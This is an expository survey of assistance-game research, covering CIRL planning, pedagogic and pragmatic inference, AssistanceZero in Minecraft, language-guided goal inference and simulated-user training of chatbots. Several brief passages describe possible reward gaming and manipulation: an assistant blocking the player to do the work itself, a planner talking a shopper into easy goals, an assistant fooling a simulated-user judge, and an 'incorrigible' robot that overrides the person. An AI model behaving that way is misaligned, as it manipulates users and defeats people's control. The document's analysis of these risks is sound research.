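Planning for teammates who hold different information is usually very hard, because each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. The general problem, a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. A CIRL game is easier because the only private information is the person's θ, which never changes.

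Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a problem with a single decision-maker. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but doesn't know θ. On each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule with one entry per goal, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The person looks up their own goal and does what the rule prescribes. The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state combines the state of the world with the goal, so the number of hidden states is

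$$|S| \cdot |\Theta|$$

A kitchen with 50 possible states and two possible meals has 100 hidden states.

If the person now prepares tomatoes, the coordinator uses the rule to update the probability of each meal by Bayes' theorem. The robot can do the same calculation because it has seen the same events and has the same rule. In any POMDP, the best action depends on the past only through the belief. The robot can therefore discard the history of play and keep only its current belief about θ, and some optimal pair of policies uses no information about the past beyond that belief and the current state of the world.

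The number of hidden states stays small, but the number of choices grows quickly because the coordinator has to choose among whole rules. There are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules for each of the robot's $|A^R|$ actions. With four actions each and two meals, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 choices per turn, and with ten meals it has more than four million. Malik and colleagues avoided nearly all of these. A planner evaluating a plan for the robot already has the robot's response to each of the person's actions. Since the person knows the goal, the planner can compute their best action for each goal directly. Only the robot's four actions are left to choose from, and exact methods ran several orders of magnitude faster. The same change lets a designer replace the perfectly rational person with a Boltzmann-rational one. In the solutions, the person sometimes takes an action that is worse for making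 the meal but signals more clearly which meal they want.

This approach yields a pair of policies that work well if both players follow them. But no one can program a person to follow a policy, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, and the robot's policy may do badly with someone who doesn't know the policy meant for them. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in which a pair interacts many times. It measures the algorithms by how far their total reward falls short of what the best pair of policies would have achieved.

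### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to show that an efficient demonstration can be the wrong one. The person moves first and makes two items: two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The goal θ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of paperclips against staples, so that *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth

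$$\theta p + (1-\theta) q$$

The robot starts with every value of θ equally likely.

Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot's expected reward for any action depends only on the average θ in its belief, so it should act as if θ equaled that average. Suppose the robot assumes, as IRL does, that the person is an expert who makes whatever is worth most on their own turn. An expert makes two staples if θ is below ½, two paperclips if it is above ½, and one of each only if it is exactly ½. If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and ½ and acts as if it were ¼. It then makes 90 staples, worth 67.5, rather than 50 of each, worth 50. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is ½ and makes 50 of each, worth 50, rather than 90 of one kind, worth 45.

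Now let the true θ be 0.49, so that the person very slightly prefers staples.

| Person makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

An expert makes two staples. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's turn.

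For any θ, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51. One of each is therefore best when 51 is at least as large as both of the other totals:

$$51 \ge 92(1-\theta) \ \text{ and } \ 51 \ge 92\theta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{41}{92} \le \theta \le \frac{51}{92}$$

This interval runs from about 0.446 to 0.554. The robot has no reason to change its policy. If the person makes one of each, the robot now infers that θ lies in the interval, whose average is still ½. If the person makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below 0.446, which makes 90 staples an even better choice. Each policy is a best response to the other. The expert's policy is not a best response to the robot's, even though the robot was expecting an expert.

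Only about 11% of the possible values of θ fall in the interval, so teaching raises the expected total just slightly, from 69 to about 69.3 when averaged over all possible values.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried teaching in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, after which the robot started again from a random square and moved on its own. The reward of a square depended on 3 or 10 features, each with a positive or negative weight that the robot had to infer by a standard form of IRL. One kind of simulated person, the expert, simply maximised reward. The other chose a path τ that balanced reward against clarity:

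$$\tau^H = \arg\max_\tau \; \phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

Here φ(τ) adds up the features along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect on average from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much reward the person will give up to make the demonstration clearer. On a map with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the best squares were and little else. The teacher visited both areas, so the robot learned about both.

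Across 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with both 3 and 10 features, the robot inferred the reward better from the teacher than from the expert and lost less reward afterwards. Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the person as moderately noisy. A robot that models the person's behaviour as random learns nothing from it, and one that models it as perfect cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that would produce the same path.

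However, the teacher was simulated, and no people took part. Its demonstrations were based on the robot's algorithm and what the robot would expect to see, which few users would know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will drift towards this kind of demonstration, but the simulation cannot test that because the teaching was built in.

### Learning the goal first, or along the way

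In the navigation task, the robot finishes learning before it acts. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, argued on the podcast TalkRL that separating learning from acting in this way loses much of what makes assistance useful. In what Shah calls *reward learning*, one module estimates what the person wants and passes the estimate to another, which acts on it. In *assistance*, a single planner does both, and it gathers information about θ only to improve its help.

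Shah's example is a robot baking a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry and can't reach her to ask, but the crust is the same for all three. The sensible plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling and finish the pie. A system with separate modules can't form this plan, because one module handles the question and the other handles the baking. A robot using hindsight optimisation, the averaging method from the robot-arm studies, would make the crust but would never plan to ask.

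Assistance also limits which questions the robot asks. Suppose the right pie is worth 9 to Alice, a wrong one is worth nothing, and answering a question takes away 1. Guessing among three fillings is worth 3 on average, and asking first is worth 8, so the robot should ask. If the only fruit in the house is apples, her answer can't change the pie, and asking just loses her 1. A module that only has to learn θ has no such limit. Shah imagines it asking Alice what colour she would paint her house and where she would like to hide if aliens came from Mars. Both answers are part of what Alice wants, but only a planner that also predicts what will happen can tell that her answer about Mars is unlikely to matter.

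The robot can also learn and help within the same task, as the helper in the simulated apartments did. A reward learner would instead watch a whole pie being made and help with the next one. According to Shah, alternating ten steps of learning with ten of acting doesn't solve the problem, because the learning and acting modules still don't share their plans.

These claims are about an assistant that plans perfectly, and Shah concedes that perfect planning is out of reach. But Shah distinguishes how a system behaves from how engineers train it. Ordinary training on human feedback could produce a system that makes the crust and then asks, so the argument for assistance doesn't depend on anyone solving the game exactly.

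### Acting so as to be understood

A *pedagogic* person chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a *pragmatic* robot interprets the person's actions with that in mind. Linguists use "pragmatic" in a similar way. For example, a listener told that some of the biscuits are gone will conclude that some are left, because a speaker who knew they were all gone would have said so.

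The difficulty is that this reasoning goes round in circles. The person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, which depends on why the robot thinks the person chose it, and so on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, stop the regress by looking for a way of acting and a way of interpreting that fit each other. Their person is Boltzmann-rational:

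$$P(a^H \mid s, b, a^R, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(s, b, a^H, a^R)\big)$$

The new element is *b*, the robot's belief. An action that corrects a mistaken belief leads to better help later, so it has a higher value *Q* and the person is more likely to choose it. The person also sees the robot's action $a^R$ before choosing. The robot uses the same formula in Bayes' rule to update its belief. *Q* and the belief update depend on each other, so Fisac and colleagues solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the task.

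In one run of the method in a simulated kitchen, the person wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot starts out believing that the person wants salad, which does. On the second turn, the person does nothing. A robot using plain IRL assumes that people act as if it already knew the recipe, so it learns nothing clear from the pause and never works out that the meal is soup. The pragmatic robot sees the same actions but reasons that someone who wanted salad and knew the robot was unsure would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

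With four recipes, the team cooked the right meal this often:

| How reliably the person chooses | Plain IRL | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The simulated people followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, so these figures show the gain possible when the robot's model of the person is right.

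Even two perfect reasoners could misunderstand each other, because more than one convention may work. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red button and a blue one. The obvious convention is to press red to ask for the red object and blue to ask for the blue one, but the reverse works just as well if both players expect it. People tend to settle on the convention that stands out, called a focal point, and a robot would have to find the same one.

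### The limit on plain IRL, and a way past it in one round

Finding this equilibrium still means planning over all the beliefs the robot might come to hold, which is too slow for most robots to do while they work. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a class of games in which a short chain of reasoning gives the exact answer. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person places the third block and the robot the fourth, each either on top or at the side. An L needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order, while a squat shape needs both at the side.

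The method works through four levels of reasoning:

- H0 is a person who builds as if alone.
- R1 is a robot that assumes it is watching H0, which makes it a plain IRL robot.
- H2 is a person who expects to be working with R1 and takes its likely response into account.
- R3 is a robot that assumes it is watching H2. This is the robot that Lazarski and Fisac propose to build.

Let *b* be the probability that R1 gives to the squat shape before the person moves. If H0 wants the squat shape, the block has to go at the side. If H0 wants the L, either place will do, so the block goes at the side half the time. When R1 sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

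$$P(\text{squat} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This probability is less than 1 unless R1 was certain to begin with. Raising β can't increase it, because the calculation is for a person who never makes a mistake. R1 will add the second side block only if the probability is above ½, which requires *b* to be above ⅓.

Suppose *b* is 0.2 and the person wants the squat shape. If they put their block at the side, R1's belief rises to only 0.33, and R1 completes an L by putting its block on top. If they put their block on top, R1 becomes certain that they want an L and completes one by putting its block at the side. The person gets an L whatever they do. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible. The same worry arises in the off-switch game, a related model of a robot that someone wants to turn off.

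But the person has only those two moves. They can't speak or take a block away. Lazarski and Fisac also leave out odd moves, such as putting the block down far from the others, which they expect would usually make a robot lose confidence and stop. A frustrated user would probably try such a move.

H2 finds a way out within the two moves. Say that a correctly placed block scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and that R1 usually, but not always, makes the move it thinks best. With *b* at 0.2 and a β of 1 for R1, the person's two moves have these expected scores, counting both players' blocks:

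| Person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Squat shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants an L now prefers to start on top, because that makes R1 certain of the goal, so a block at the side signals the squat shape. R3 accounts for this. If the person is perfectly rational, R3 becomes certain of the squat shape as soon as it sees a block at the side, however unlikely it thought that shape before. Starting the chain from H0 also solves the problem of choosing a convention, which arose with the coloured buttons.

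The signal doesn't reduce the reward, since an L can start either way. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one pass through the four levels gives an optimal pair of policies whenever each goal has moves that H2 would choose only for that goal and that don't reduce the reward. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

Few household tasks are likely to meet these conditions. Each goal needs its own move, so two moves can separate only two goals. The paperclips game doesn't meet the conditions either, because at θ = 0.49 the clearer signal yields 0.02 less reward. The result also depends on R1 sometimes making mistakes. If R1 always made its best move, someone who wanted the squat shape would get an L either way and would have no reason to choose the side, so the signal would disappear. For priors below ⅓, the precision with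 which the person has to choose grows exponentially with how reliable they think R1 is.

### People who are not teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already raised the more general objection that a pragmatic robot assumes people are teaching when often they are not. In one of their examples, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. People who don't mind the grass walk on it half the time, or always if they are teaching. The robot then sees someone walk on the pavement. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a literal robot, which assumes that nobody is teaching, puts the probability that the grass is off limits at ⅔. This is the same calculation as for the blocks, with *b* at ½. A pragmatic robot is certain that the grass is off limits, which is unjustified if the person was only out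 for a walk.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one. Write *U* for the payoff that person and robot share:

$$U(\text{teaching, pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{teaching, literal}) \ge U(\text{not teaching, literal}) \ge U(\text{not teaching, pragmatic})$$

When a person teaches, a pragmatic robot does at least as well as a literal one, because it is the best response to a teacher. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, because the teacher picks actions that suit it at least as well as ordinary behaviour does. When the person isn't teaching, the literal robot is the best response, so it does at least as well as the pragmatic one. This ranking applies to every game with a shared payoff, so a designer who doesn't know whether people will teach risks less with a literal robot.

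The blocks illustrate the ranking. If *b* stays at 0.2 and people make no mistakes, R1 always ends up with an L, so it is right for 80% of people, whether they teach or not. R3 is right for everyone who teaches, but for only 60% of people who don't, because half of those who want an L start at the side and get the squat shape.

Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or cost 2 points a step, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only from their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. A pragmatic robot inferred the reward significantly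 less well from people who weren't teaching than a literal robot did from people who were. With the people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, but not significantly.

The pragmatic robot won when simulated teachers behaved exactly as the model predicts, so the problem was that real people behaved differently. Some participants may not have been teaching at all, since the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot. Real people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

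A more accurate model of people didn't help the pragmatic robot, and Milli and Dragan show how that can happen. A model may predict behaviour better overall because it better predicts actions that reveal the goal under any model, yet be worse at predicting the ambiguous actions, where inference is needed. In their small example with nine observations, the true goals have a joint probability of 0.125 under the better predictor and 0.148 under the worse one.

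Lazarski and Fisac reply that accuracy is the wrong measure, because a pragmatic robot responds more strongly than a literal one to what the person does, whether or not its model of the person is correct. They argue that this stronger response gives the person more control over the outcome and counters the overconfidence of literal robots.

This changes the standard more than it answers the objection, but the blocks example suggests that the new standard is worth having. With R1, the 20% of people who want the squat shape never get it, however they play. With R3, only people who want an L and begin at the side get the wrong shape, and they could have got the L by beginning on top. R3 also gets more shapes right overall than R1 if more than three quarters of the people who want an L begin on top. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only by calculation, so they did not show whether users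 would pick up the convention after a mistake or two.

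## Assistance games with very many goals and with language

Most of the assistance games described so far have only a handful of goals, such as a sandwich or a soup. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier games across the field had around ten possible goals or fewer, usually in small flat grids where someone collects lemons or gemstones. The simulated apartments of Puig and colleagues had 661 goals, but a computer can still list that many. Researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for anything more complex because planning without knowing the goal is intractable in general, and because the assistant needs a model of how people act, which may be wrong.

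### A house with a hidden plan

Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft game to test this, with about 10^400 possible goals. Its world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. The goal is a house from a collection that people had built for an earlier project. Only the player sees the goal. The player and the assistant each have over 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment, since neither can break air or place a block out of reach. Their shared reward goes up by 1 whenever either of them places or breaks a block and brings the structure closer to the goal, and down by 1 whenever the change takes it further away.

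Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant using a fixed model of the player and *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. In PPO, a neural network acts, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When it couldn't, it built nothing useful, and the simulated player needed 203 actions, compared with 200 when working alone.

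The reward explains why. If a block has probability *p* of being right, placing it is worth

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

on average, which is negative unless *p* is above ½. An untrained network that is right one time in ten loses 0.8 per block, while standing still loses nothing. The evidence that could teach it to do better is faint. The reward also depends on the player's blocks, a sensible guess sometimes turns out wrong, and a game can last 1,500 steps. PPO therefore learns to stop building before it has learned to predict the house.

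Laidlaw and colleagues improved PPO's results slightly by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for correct placements. They point out that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own work may gain by stopping the player from acting so that it can do the work itself.

### AssistanceZero

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the house from deciding what to build. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules, so it can work out where each move leads and who has won. An assistant can't work out the next state, which depends on what the player does, or the reward, which depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero has a neural network predict both. The network takes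 in the whole history of the game and has four outputs:

- a policy, which gives a probability to each action the assistant might take;
- a value, which estimates the total reward still to come;
- a prediction of the house, which gives the probability of each block type at each position;
- a prediction of the player's next action.

The program then searches a tree of possible futures. At each point *h* in the tree, it tries the assistant action *a* with the highest score:

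$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h,a)}$$

*Q* is the average result of trying that action so far, π is the network's policy, *N* counts how often the search has tried each action, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The second term favours actions that have a high probability under π but that the search has rarely tried. The program then samples the player's response from the network's prediction and works out the new state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses, weighted by their predicted probabilities. It repeats these steps until it reaches a point it hasn't visited before, where it uses the network's value output instead of playing out the rest of the game. It then updates the averages along the path and starts again from the initial state. After many runs, it favours the action it has tried most often.

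Because the reward is a sum over single blocks, the assistant doesn't have to average over 10^400 houses one by one, which no computer could do. The network only needs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers. If it gives stone a probability of 0.7 at some corner, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At a probability of 0.4, placing it would be worth −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait. Adding up rewards block by block is a large part of why so many goals are manageable, but it may not work for every task. In the kitchen game of Malik and colleagues, only a complete and correct meal earned a reward, so a separate probability for each ingredient would not be enough.

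The network makes new predictions after every simulated response, so the search can account for what the player's next moves will reveal. Hindsight optimisation, the method used on the robot arms, can't do this.

Training takes place in simulation, where the program can look up the true house afterwards. It minimises a loss with five parts. The first moves the policy towards the actions the search preferred, and the second moves the value towards the reward the pair went on to collect. The third and fourth penalise the network for giving low probability to the true house and to what the simulated player did. The fifth penalises it for moving too far from the predictions about the house that it made when it first played the game, which limits overfitting to the most recent houses. Without this fifth part, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18% in a smaller test. Without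 a memory of earlier steps, the assistant was no help.

Over 1,000 games with houses that it had not seen in training, and with a simulated player that imitated people, AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the structure:

| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with both changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
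| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computing time during play.

### Eight models of a player

These results depend on the simulated player, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways to make one. They trained two models to build houses for reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model is close to the Boltzmann-rational person of earlier sections. Three others used *behaviour cloning*, in which a network learns to predict people's recorded actions. The recordings covered 18 games by five people, who played half the games alone and half with an experienced player helping. One cloned model learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both. The last three models each combined one of these cloned networks with a tree search, a method called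 piKL. The search looks for actions that earn reward but starts from the cloned network's predictions.

The table shows the two reward-trained models and the cloned and piKL models that were trained on all 18 games. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions when they play alone. It is high when the model gives those actions low probability.

| Model of the player | Cross-entropy | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
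|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The near-optimal builders worked far faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The cloning model predicted actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors lead it into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors. The piKL model predicted almost as well and kept pace with people, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted a setting that affects its speed to match human speed.

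They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the piKL players did best overall, and those trained with the two near-optimal players did worst. This is a problem for methods that assume people are roughly rational. A Boltzmann-rational model may be good enough to tell which of two cups someone wants, but here it was a poor guide to how people build a house.

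### Sixteen people and an expert

For the study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the piKL-trained assistant with a second one, trained roughly as companies train chatbots before any human feedback. The second assistant first learned to predict the moves in 10,000 simulated games without seeing the plans, then learned to imitate the human helper in the recorded games. With the piKL player, it built 3% of the house and saved about four actions out of 245, whereas AssistanceZero built 26% and saved 66.

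Sixteen people took part. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how well AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

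So a large number of goals does not by itself rule out assistance games. But the study covered one kind of task and had few participants. The participants copied a plan the experimenters gave them, so nobody changed their mind or worked out what they wanted along the way. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine games with the human helper to learn from, and might have done better with more.

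The study also lacks a full comparison with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the usual way to finish training a chatbot, in which people compare responses and the chatbot is trained to produce more like the ones they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues left it out because more than half of an assistant's actions in the game are usually movements, and it is hard to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The reason is fair, but it remains unclear whether assistance games work better than the method they are supposed to replace.

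### Words and actions together

The Minecraft players couldn't talk to their assistant. People who can talk often leave a lot unsaid, because they expect the listener to see what they are doing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CLIPS that infers a person's goal from both their actions and their words. In one of the paper's household examples, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The listener has to infer from the plates how many to bring.

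CLIPS assumes that the person has worked out a joint plan for both partners, carries out their own part, and sometimes mentions a few important steps of it. If θ is the goal and π the joint plan, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta, \pi \mid \text{actions}, \text{words}) \propto P(\theta, \pi)\, P(\text{actions} \mid \pi)\, P(\text{words} \mid \pi)$$

CLIPS uses a planner to get the probability of the person's actions under each goal. To interpret what the person says, it lists short commands that would summarise part of the plan, and a language model estimates how likely the person's sentence would be if they were giving each command. Suppose two goals are equally likely at first, and the person's walk is three times as likely under the first goal and their sentence four times as likely. The odds on the first goal are then 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. The walk alone would give 0.75 and the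 sentence alone 0.80.

Like the robot arm of Javdani and colleagues, CLIPS leaves its own actions out of this calculation. If it included them, an assistant that had not moved yet could infer that the person must want something that needs no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 household problems. In one puzzle, the person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the gem, and CLIPS fetches both. In another, it isn't clear which of two red doors the person means, so it opens the one that leads to both of the likely gems. On average, it gave these probabilities to the true goal:

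| Method | Gem puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – |

A perfect score is impossible because some puzzles don't contain enough evidence to determine the goal. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, barely beat the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. It is now several generations old, so comparing CLIPS with it is mainly of historical interest. The gap between CLIPS and the methods that use only words or only actions is more informative, because it shows how much each source of evidence adds.

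CLIPS goes through every possible goal one by one, which works when the goal is one of four gems but not in an open conversation. It also never asks a question, because it chooses actions the same way hindsight optimisation does.

### Goals that a language model writes down

Someone shopping for a party may start with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and then remember that one guest can't have dairy. No designer could have listed this goal in advance, and it wasn't fixed when the conversation began. In *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) allow for such goals by replacing the single hidden θ of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with a set of goals, written as sentences, that can grow, shrink and change. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied. The revised paper is titled *Flexible Agent Alignment with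 Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*.

Exact inference over all possible sentences is out of the question, so their method, GOOD, has a language model approximate each step. After each exchange, the model proposes new sets of goals and drops those that no longer fit. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets two at a time and judges which is likelier given the conversation. A win adds two points to a set's score α, and a loss adds two to β. If both sets seem equally likely, each gets a point for a win, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets a point for a loss. GOOD then rates each set by its share of wins:

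$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

It treats a set as likely if this share is high and is based on enough comparisons. The input to the language model that chooses the next action also shows which sets are still doubtful, so the model can talk about those first.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. On each task, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per exchange. GOOD had several chances to come out ahead, which weakens this evidence. The users were also simulated, and another language model scored the results, though its ratings of the final shopping baskets and robot actions largely agreed with those of human raters.

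GOOD ranks goals well, but it can only rank those the language model proposes. In a smaller test on 30 multiple-choice questions, when the right answer was among 20 candidates, pairwise comparison picked it every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only a third of the time, no better than answering the question directly.

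If goals can change and the reward is the number of current goals satisfied, a sufficiently capable planner could increase the reward by talking the shopper into many easy goals. GOOD doesn't plan far enough ahead to do this, but nothing in the definition rules it out.

### What a pair can learn by repetition

None of these systems has a performance guarantee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove one for a simpler game that a person and an assistant play over *T* rounds. In each round, the person sees a goal θ, which can differ from round to round, and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

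They compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Their learning methods run in a reasonable time and guarantee at least

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right) \times \text{best total} \;-\; \text{a shortfall that grows roughly as } T^{3/4}$$

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. Because the shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the shortfall per round shrinks, and in the long run the pair earns at least 63% of the best total on average. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person's actions signal a change of policy, the shortfall grows only as about √*T*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is then 100 instead of 1,000.

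A simple case shows where the 63% comes from. Suppose a person has *k* buttons, and the assistant can cook many dishes, each of which suits some of the person's moods. The two must agree on which dish each button orders. The person can then get a suitable dish whenever one of the chosen dishes suits their mood, so the best choice is the *k* dishes that together suit the most moods. Computer scientists call this problem maximum coverage, and checking every combination takes far too long when there are many dishes.

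A quick method is to keep adding the dish that suits the most moods not yet covered. However far this falls short of the best *k* dishes at some point, at least one of those dishes would close 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* choices, the remaining gap is therefore at most

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the best total. That is 30% for three buttons, and it rises towards 1/*e*, or 37%, as the number of buttons grows. The method always achieves at least the other 63%. Every assistance game of this kind has the same property of diminishing returns, which is what the learning methods exploit.

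Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that 63% is also the limit for covering problems. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient learning method can guarantee a larger share in assistance games unless RP = NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised method can solve, with a limited chance of wrongly answering no. Few researchers expect the two classes to be equal. The limit applies to the worst case, so a particular game may be much easier.

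The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The person, like the assistant, must follow a learning algorithm, and the person's policy must change rarely so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant must see the reward after every round, which household robots seldom do. The sequence of goals must also be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show fundamental limits on what the pair can learn if goals may depend on earlier rounds, as when a shopper's goals change in response to the assistant's suggestions.

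### Training language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end by proposing a way to train chatbots. Messages would be the actions, and the hidden goals would come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another, which could see the task description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained over whole conversations would have a reason to ask about unclear requests. It would also gain little by fooling the user, because the judge would still give it a low score if the task was incomplete.

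Several groups have since trained assistants in much the same way, without calling the setup an assistance game. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), an assistant practises with a simulated user, and only the user knows what an ambiguous question means. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues showed the user's intent to the simulated user and the judges but not to the assistant, a small model with 3 billion parameters.

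Suh and colleagues' results resemble those from Minecraft. They trained one assistant with an ordinary language model instructed to play the user, and another with a model that had learned to imitate real chatbot users from their messages. In a study with 283 people, the first assistant did no better than an untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons, while the second won 58%. Suh and colleagues think this is because role-playing models are too predictable, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Using a larger model as the simulated user helped only when it had learned from real users. The advantage was greatest in open-ended work such as creative writing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or programming.

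These assistants learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, without keeping an explicit belief about the goal. That approach failed in Minecraft, but a language model can give useful answers before this training starts, so it is less likely to learn that doing nothing is safest.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user instead of a separate judge. This produced better assistants and required much less computation. But this change removes the safeguard in Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal, since an assistant that fools the simulated user might receive a high reward.

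REVOIR, which needs no training, again uses an explicit belief about what the user wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a "conversational assistance game" in which a language model keeps a weighted list of what the user might mean and asks a question only when the answer is likely to be useful enough to justify asking. On simulated cooking tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

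## Coordinating through experience with many partners

AssistanceZero and REVOIR both keep an explicit estimate of what the person wants. Some researchers think an assistant can help a new person without such an estimate if it has worked with enough different partners, or in enough different places. They argue that inferring goals requires a model of human behavior, and any such model will be wrong about some people.

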